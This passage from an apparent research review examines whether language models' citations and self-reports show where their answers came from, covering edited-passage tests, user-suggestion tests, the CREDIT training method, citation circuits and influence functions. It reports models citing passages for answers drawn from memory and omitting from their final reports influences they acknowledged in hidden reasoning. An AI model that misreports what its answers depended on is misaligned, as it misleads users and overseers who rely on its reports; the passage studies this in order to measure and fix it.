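| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. The presence of a citation was therefore almost useless for telling where a claim came from. The two smallest models cited both kinds of claim less often, probably because they were worse at following the format.

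The rates in the first column are less reliable because they depend on how far the program moved the date. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the share from memory was 8.5% when the false date was two to five years off and 17.6% when it was more than a century off. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the rates partly reflect sensible rejection of absurd dates, so a model may reject a passage that it would have used with the right date.

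Small oversights in the editing also affect the results. An early version changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the year. Fixing this lowered the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%.

In 25.7% of the largest Qwen model's records, the answer included the false value from the passages, a different value presented as the true one, and an objection that the source seemed wrong. The researchers counted these answers as coming from the passages.

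Abbas and colleagues also tested whether automatic support checks would catch the misleading citations. These checks use a model that predicts whether a passage entails a claim, and their scores distinguished claims drawn from memory from claims drawn from the passages no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues argue that the failure is structural because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That explanation holds for ordinary use, where the passage often gives the same date that the model remembers, but it doesn't fit their own test, where the cited passage no longer contained the claimed value. In that test, the checkers missed a plain contradiction between 1866 and 1037.

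How much the passages changed the model's predictions at the disputed value was a more promising signal. One such measure had an average AUC of 0.79 across the six models, but it mostly showed whether the model already knew the fact, not whether it used that knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could make 220 claims without any passages, yet it still followed the edited passage in 191 of them. Even at the detector's best setting, fewer than half of the claims it flagged had come from memory.

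### Reports about a user's suggestion

Frontier models also do badly when asked outright what an answer depended on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models trivia questions with a suggested answer, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The model had to end its response with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none".

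The researchers tested whether the suggestion affected the answer by removing it and asking the question four more times. Let $c$ be the number of those answers that match the suggestion.

- The suggestion was influential if the model gave the suggested answer and $c \le 1$.
- It was not influential if the model gave a different answer, or if $c \ge 3$.
- If the model gave the suggested answer and $c = 2$, the researchers left the case out.

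Suppose a user suggests that the Ambrey lighthouse was first lit in 1874, and the model answers 1874. If it gives 1874 in all four attempts without the suggestion, it didn't need the suggestion and should write "none". If it gives 1902 in all four attempts instead, it should name the user.

A model can make two kinds of error. An omission leaves out a suggestion that changed the answer, and a false attribution names one that made no difference. Balanced accuracy gives both equal weight by averaging the share of influential suggestions that the model names and the share of other suggestions that it leaves out. A model that always writes "none" scores 0.50, as does one that always names the user. These are seven of the eleven frontier models in the test:

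| Model | Names the suggestion when it mattered | Names it when it didn't | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Most of the models rarely reported that a suggestion had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini did so more often, but it named the user almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference. Suggestions seldom changed the strongest models' answers. Claude Opus 5.5 changed only 126 answers in a test with 1,708 questions and both a right and a wrong suggestion for each.

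The test measures a suggestion's influence by its effect on the answer, so it can't detect a suggestion that only made the model more confident in the answer it would have given anyway. Zhou and colleagues count such a suggestion as having no influence.

### Training models to report what changed their answers

Zhou and colleagues then used the removal test to train better reports. Their method, CREDIT, has four steps:

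1. The model answers questions that come with a suggestion, a retrieved passage, a search result or another AI's answer.
2. The researchers remove that information and ask four more times to see whether it was influential.
3. A program rewrites the last line of the model's response to match the result. It leaves the reasoning and the answer alone.
4. The model trains on the corrected responses.

No person has to label anything, because the labels come from the model's own behaviour. The results for user suggestions on new questions were much better than before:

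| Model | All answers, before | All answers, after | Answers that match the suggestion, before | Answers that match the suggestion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), 7 billion | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

A fourth model, based on Llama, went from 0.62 to 0.85 on all answers.

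The last two columns matter most, because a program could score 0.76 to 0.89 on all answers just by naming the user as the source whenever the answer matched the suggestion. Readers can see that match without the model's report. The same rule scores 0.50 on the matching answers alone. The trained models did clearly better on these, so their reports contained information about what the answer depended on.

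The correct labels were essential, since a model trained on the same lines in shuffled order stayed at a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Explaining the removal test in the prompt hardly helped the smaller Qwen model, which reached 0.51. Another version learned to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, which users don't see. Its balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the final line, so the model could acknowledge an influence in its reasoning and omit it from the final line.

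The models also learned something narrower than a general ability to report sources. When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on user suggestions alone, its accuracy on search results fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to name either the user or nothing. When it was trained on all four kinds of information, it improved on some kinds it hadn't seen, such as a claim of expertise (0.68 to 0.79), but its accuracy barely changed on notes in the system prompt (0.62 to 0.63).

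Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. A model could learn to write "none" for easy questions and name the user when the answer is obscure, which would only be a good guess about its own behaviour. But CREDIT beat a simpler method that asks the untrained model whether it knows the answer, so the model's judgement of question difficulty doesn't fully explain CREDIT's performance.

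### How a trace can exist while citations mislead

Afendulev and colleagues found that reports follow an internal trace almost perfectly, while the other two experiments found that citations and reports reveal little about the source. These results are compatible, partly because the experiments use different standards. When a model that already knows the capital of France reads it in the context and reports "context", Afendulev and colleagues count that as the expected report. Under the removal test, the same report would be a false attribution, because the model would have answered "Paris" without the context. A trace that records the presence of a relevant document would produce this pattern, with perfect reports by the first standard and errors by the second.

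Citations may also depend on different parts of the model's computation than answers do. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the parts of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that decide whether to add "[1]" after an answer. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied activations from one run to the other to see which changed the model's preference for a citation over a full stop.

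An important early step was matching names in the question to names in the document. If the document said that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and the question asked for Uganda's capital, the model's internal state at "Uganda" in the question carried a signal that the name had already appeared. Changing that state was enough to restore or break the citation. Many other components contributed later, and disrupting just one of them removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour.

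The state at the answer was not among the strongest influences, although some late components did act there. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model may decide whether to cite in parallel with working out the answer. They didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't show that the two processes are separate. A useful next test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. If the model answered "Kampala" from memory and cited that document, the name match would have caused the citation.

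This would explain the citations that Abbas and colleagues found. The model would have cited the passages about the Seljuk Empire because they matched the question, regardless of where the date came from. A habit of citing may also contribute. In that test, 12.6% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's claims came from memory when the prompt included four worked examples of cited answers, compared with 5.4% without examples. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the examples make the model cite more readily, which gives it more chances to cite wrongly.

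A model may also contain a signal that it doesn't use when writing. CREDIT's gains suggest that models have usable information about what their answers depended on but normally don't report it, though a model could have acquired some of that information in training.

### From supplied documents to training documents

Researchers can quickly delete or swap the cache entries for a document in the input, but a pretraining document has no such entries. CREDIT needs only four extra answers to label each example, whereas labelling a citation of a training document in the same way would take a new training run, which would be too expensive at scale.

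The source reports are also too coarse to identify a pretraining document. "Knowledge" covers everything the model learned in training, and the directions and probes only separate that from the input. If a model recalls the date of the Ambrey lighthouse, "knowledge" is an accurate report whether the date came from the memoir or the register. These experiments don't show that the cache holds a trace of one rather than the other.

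The Llama model's citations depended on a name that appeared in both the document and the question. A similar failure is likely in models that cite from memory, which can rely on surnames in identifiers or words in titles.

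## Whether a citation from memory shows where the knowledge came from

The citation scores in the training experiments measure whether a document supports the answer, or whether it is the one the researchers expected. A model could do well on both without having learned the answer from the documents it cites. To test whether it did, researchers would have to compare its citations with what happens when the cited documents are left out of its training, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Some indirect evidence from the existing experiments suggests that a model can easily cite a document that supports the answer but isn't where the model learned it.

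### What removing a document would change

A document belongs to an answer's causal origin if the model would have been less likely to give that answer without it. For a document $d$ in a training collection $D$, the effect on the answer $a$ to a question $q$ is

$$\Delta(d) = \log P(a \mid q; \theta_{D}) - \log P(a \mid q; \theta_{D \setminus d})$$

Here $\theta_D$ are the weights after training on the whole collection, and $\theta_{D \setminus d}$ are those after training again on everything except $d$. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) calls this kind of comparison "leave-one-out".

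Suppose the lighthouse memoir is the only document that gives the date of the first lighting. The full model gives "1874" a probability of 0.90, and the model retrained without the memoir gives it 0.01. With natural logarithms, the memoir's effect is ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.50. Now suppose that five documents give the date, and that any four of them teach it almost as well as all five:

| Documents that give the date | Documents removed | Probability of "1874" afterwards | Effect |
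|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | That one | 0.01 | 4.50 |
| 5 | Any one | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 5 | All five | 0.01 | 4.50 |

The effects of removing each of the five documents separately add up to about 0.06, roughly 1% of the effect of removing all five together. The model learned the date from these documents, but no single one is the source. If it cites only one, the choice is arbitrary, and a complete answer would cite all five.

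Effects this small are also hard to measure. Sindlinger and colleagues note that leave-one-out results are very sensitive to randomness in retraining and tend to miss the effects of groups of documents. Retraining with the documents in a different order could move the probability from 0.90 to 0.88, a bigger change than removing one of the five.

Researchers could instead train many models on random halves of the collection and average each document's effect. If any one of the five documents is enough to teach the date, a document matters only when the other four are absent, which happens in one in 16 cases. Its average effect is therefore 4.50/16 = 0.28. This is much easier to detect than 0.01, but it is the same for all five documents, so it still doesn't identify one of them as the source.

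Some answers don't come from a document that states the fact. In one study that Sindlinger and colleagues review, models recalled facts even though the researchers found no training passage that mentioned both names involved. They attributed this to the models' expectations about likely answers and to related facts. For example, a model might guess that someone born in Amsterdam speaks Dutch. If constrained decoding then forces the model to cite a document, no single title can fully explain where the answer came from.

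### Does the link between fact and identifier show the origin?

Huang and colleagues argue that a citation from memory does show where the knowledge came from. In active indexing, each fact appears in the training text next to its document's identifier. They write that producing the identifier later therefore "simultaneously evidences both data lineage and factual entailment", meaning that it shows both that the fact came from the document and that the document supports it. Their experiments measure only whether the cited document supports the fact and whether it matches the gold document, so they don't test whether the model learned the fact from that document.

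The argument has some merit. A string like "ard-whi" appears only in training text tied to one document. Unless the model is guessing, it can produce that string after a fact only because it learned to pair the two from that text. A search engine's citation, by contrast, is not evidence that the model trained on the page.

But learning a fact is separate from learning which document to pair it with. Suppose a model learns the lighthouse date from the memoir during ordinary pretraining, and the developer then continues training on the register with its title attached. The model learns that the register contains the date and cites the register from then on, even though it learned the date from the memoir. A model can even learn a wrong pairing, such as the links to neighbouring documents that Khalifa and colleagues had to prevent.

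The citation depends on the words of the answer but need not depend on how the model arrived at them. This weakens a second argument for trusting the citation, which is that the model generates it from the same weights as the answer and with the answer in view. Khalifa and colleagues train their model to predict the document's identifier given the question and the answer, so a different answer can lead to a different citation. Huang and colleagues' model named the right document more often for correct answers that the researchers supplied than for its own. That looks more like matching a title to a text than recalling where the knowledge came from.

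### Three reasons for doubt

The first is that training rewards citing a document that supports the answer. Khalifa and colleagues want a model to cite the documents "from which it acquired its relevant parametric knowledge", but they train and score it on whether the cited document contains the answer. No label in either project depends on what the model would have answered without the document. A model that learned every fact from gossip sites but always cited a supporting encyclopedia article would get a perfect score.

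Better labels might fix this. Zhou and colleagues improved models' reports about user suggestions by removing each suggestion and checking whether the answer changed. The check takes little compute, since a single extra answer would have reproduced their labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. That figure is optimistic, because the answer was one of the four used to make the labels. But they point out that each additional piece of information needs its own set of answers, and that pieces that matter only jointly have to be removed together. Five training documents can be removed in 31 different combinations, and testing each one would take a training run instead of a few extra answers.

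The second reason is that the answer and the citation may be separate skills. Khalifa and colleagues trained one version of their model with random eight-digit identifiers in place of the ones made from surnames:

| Identifiers | Questions answered correctly | Right document cited, among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Made from surnames | 88.8% | 47.3% |
| Random digits | 95.9% | 39.8% |

Random identifiers, which rule out guessing from surnames, lowered the citation score by 7.5 points to 39.8%. The researchers suggest that some of the drop may be because digits are harder to associate with facts than fragments of words are. A model that had learned only which people each document mentions would be right very roughly a quarter of the time, so the score suggests that this model had linked at least some individual facts to their documents.

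The table gives less reason to think that a citation shows where the knowledge came from. The answers got better while the citations got worse, which would be odd if the model recalled a fact and its source together. Two earlier results raise the same doubt. In BioCite, copying facts into other documents improved the answers but not the citations, and active indexing greatly improved citations to scientific papers but barely changed the answers.

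Even if stating a fact and citing its source are separate skills, the citation can still show where the model learned the fact. If the model learned both the fact and its pairing with the source from the same document, the citation identifies the origin, however the model stores the two. Its accuracy therefore depends on how the developer arranged the training data, and the citation is wrong when the model learned the fact in one place and the pairing in another.

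The third reason, that the model writes the citation after the answer and so can't have been guided by it, is the weakest. The origin of an answer is settled during training, before the model writes either part, so a citation can be right or wrong whichever comes first. The relevant test is Šekrst's causation condition, which requires that the citation would have been different if the model had learned the answer elsewhere. Afendulev and colleagues found cached traces showing that some information about the source can carry over from answering to reporting, but only about whether the answer came from memory or from a supplied document.

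### What the training experiments show about origin

Each fact in BioCite has only one source document, so the 47.3% score measures both whether the cited document supports the fact and whether the model learned the fact from it. The score therefore can't show which document the model would cite if one supported the fact but the model had learned it from another. Testing that requires at least two documents per fact, and Khalifa and colleagues left citation with several sources to later work.

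The experiments on real documents contain a rough removal test, although Huang and colleagues ran it for another purpose. They trained some models to cite without first training them on the labelled documents. Comparing these with the fully trained models shows what happens when the whole labelled collection is missing:

| Questions | Model and method | Answer score, without and with the collection | Citation precision, without and with |
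|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA (fictional documents) | Qwen, 7 billion, active indexing | 24.2% and 31.9% | 0.9% and 24.4% |
| ASQA (Wikipedia) | Qwen, 7 billion, active indexing | 19.1% and 27.6% | 20.0% and 30.9% |
| TriviaQA (Wikipedia) | Llama, 1 billion, passive indexing | 34.7% and 31.3% | 59.6% and 61.4% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | Llama, 1 billion, passive indexing | 26.0% and 25.3% | 55.9% and 54.7% |

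For the Llama model, the labelled Wikipedia articles made almost no difference to either score. It must have learned most of these facts and titles in its original pretraining, perhaps from the articles themselves, from copies of them, or from other pages on the same subjects. The model could cite an article correctly in any of these cases.

On RepliQA, the model's answer score without the fictional documents was about three-quarters of its score with them. Some of the correctly cited answers would therefore probably have passed the grading even if the model had never read the document. A correct citation on RepliQA is thus weaker evidence that the answer came from the cited document than one would expect given that the documents are fictional.

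Active indexing also complicates a removal test because the text it generates repeats the documents' facts and titles. Deleting only the original document would probably leave both the fact and the citation in place. A fair test would have to delete the generated text as well, but each fact-to-source example in that text also gives the model practice at citing other documents.

The generated text can also introduce errors, such as the wrong decade for the television western *Alias Smith and Jones*. A model that learned this error would probably cite the Wikipedia article on Jack Arnold. Someone tracing the error would not find it in that article and could not get from the citation to the generated text that caused it.

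### Estimates from outside the model

Training-data attribution tries to estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining. Many methods use influence functions, which score a training passage $z$ for an answer $z'$ as

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, and $\nabla L$ (the gradient) lists how the loss would change with each weight. The score is high when the weight changes that help the model predict the passage also help it predict the answer. The matrix $H$ adjusts for how the gradients change as the weights move. $H$ is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so each method approximates it differently.

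These estimates often point to different passages from the ones a person would cite. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all 365 million training passages of an 8-billion-parameter model for the sources of 5,415 facts. BM25, a search formula, ranked a passage stating the fact in its top ten 84.5% of the time, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar, their method for estimating influence. Retraining would have taken too much compute, so they measured influence by giving the finished model one more training step on a passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, and BM25's by 0.83. For the answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu, a professor in California. The measure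 favours TrackStar somewhat, because TrackStar compares gradients, which comes close to predicting the effect of a single training step. The measure can also miss the passage that first taught a fact, since another step on that passage changes little if the model already predicts the fact well. The gap between the passages that influence an answer and those that support it narrowed as models improved, but did not close.

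Influence scores are not a reliable way to check citations. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three influence methods by training pairs of small models, one on data that included the sentences containing a certain fact or grammatical construction and one on data without them. A fact counted as learned from those sentences if the full model rated the true statement above every alternative and the reduced model did not. The passages that the methods ranked as influential were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or construction. If a model's citation conflicts with an influence score, either could be wrong.

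Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) come closer to the conditions for a fair comparison in *DataDignity*. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, then trained nine open models on them. They asked each model short questions about the articles and tested whether a separate program could identify the article behind each answer. The collection includes "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but delete or change the facts needed for the answer, so a program that only matches topics will mistake them for the source.

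Their best method is a small network that compares features of the answer, including the model's internal state, with features of each article. The researchers trained it on answers about 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest. The table shows how often a correct article or a rewritten version of it was in the top ten, averaged over the nine models:

| Kind of question | Best of eleven search methods | Trained network |
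|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect or needing several steps | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average over all five kinds | 37.3% | 52.2% |

The network identifies sources from outside the nine models, none of which had to cite anything. Li and colleagues also didn't retrain a model without the articles that ranked highest, and they caution that a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation". Their scores can't be compared with the 88.4% that Huang and colleagues report for the right title appearing in a model's top ten, because the documents and questions differ and that model was trained by citing every document. But someone could train the same nine models to cite these articles from memory and compare the two approaches directly. The anti-documents would be especially useful for detecting a model that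 cites by topic.

The closest comparison between citing documents and removing them involves retrieved documents. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a system that read ten documents and correctly answered that two film directors had the same nationality. It cited the two documents that contain the evidence, so its citations would have passed any check of whether they support the answer. When the researchers removed the documents one at a time, removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or the set of citations. This is one example, and some of those removals may have changed only the citations.

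### Experiments that would settle the question

Researchers could use invented facts to test citations from memory against the effects of actually removing documents from the training data. Because each fact would concern a different person or place, one training run could leave out a different document for each of thousands of facts. Four runs as long as Huang and colleagues' longest would take about 1,300 GPU-hours.

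One experiment could separate learning a fact from learning to cite it by putting each fact in two documents. For example, the memoir could state the lighthouse date in 20 different wordings but show its identifier only once. The register could state the date once, with 20 practice examples that go from the date to the register's identifier. To keep these examples from also teaching the date, the researchers would ignore the model's errors on the date in them, much as Gao and colleagues ignored errors on web addresses. The two kinds of document would trade roles for half of the facts, in case the model tends to cite one kind. Retraining without each document would confirm which one taught the fact. If the model still cited the memoir, that would suggest its citations depend on where it learned the fact, while citing the register would suggest they depend on which identifier it practiced.

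A second experiment would train two models on the same documents, but swap the identifiers within each pair of documents for the second model. If the second model's citations were swapped too, it must have learned them from the identifiers and not inferred them from the content. This would not show which document the knowledge came from, but swapping the identifiers later in training could. Suppose a model first learns the date from the memoir, and a short later phase repeats the date with the register's identifier. If the model switches to citing the register, but retraining without the later phase leaves it just as likely to give the date, then its citations follow the most recent identifier.

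The most direct experiment is to remove the cited document. The comparison matters here, because removing any document that states a fact may make the answer less likely. The researchers would need one run without the cited document and another without an uncited document that states the same fact, and would then average over many facts:

$$\text{citation advantage} = \overline{\Delta(\text{cited})} - \overline{\Delta(\text{uncited but supporting})}$$

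An advantage near zero would mean that the citation shows only that the document supports the answer, not that the model learned it there. The test would work best on facts supported by two documents of unequal influence, because removing one of five similar documents has almost no effect, whichever one the model cites.

The possible results would have different practical consequences:

| Result | Auditing what an answer depends on | Copyright claims | Tracing an error |
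|---|---|---|---|
| The model cites the document that taught the fact, despite more practice at citing another | Citations are usable evidence, with a known error rate | A citation is some evidence that the model learned from that work | Start with the cited document |
| The model cites the document it practised citing most | Citations mainly reflect the developer's choice of practice examples | A citation is no evidence of whose work taught the fact | The error may come from a document the model never cites |
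| Citations follow a late change of labels | A developer can change the citations and leave the knowledge as it was | A developer can move credit from one work to another | Relabelling can hide the page that introduced the error |
| Removing the cited document matters no more than removing another that states the fact | Citations help readers check an answer but not trace it | The cited work has no better claim than the others | Correcting the cited document alone may not fix the answer |

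Even the first result would help only a little in a copyright dispute. Copyright generally protects an author's wording, not the facts, so showing that a model learned a date from a memoir would not by itself show infringement. The citation could help establish that the developer trained on the memoir, but a model with constrained decoding can cite only titles on the developer's list, and that list would be better evidence of training than the model's citation.
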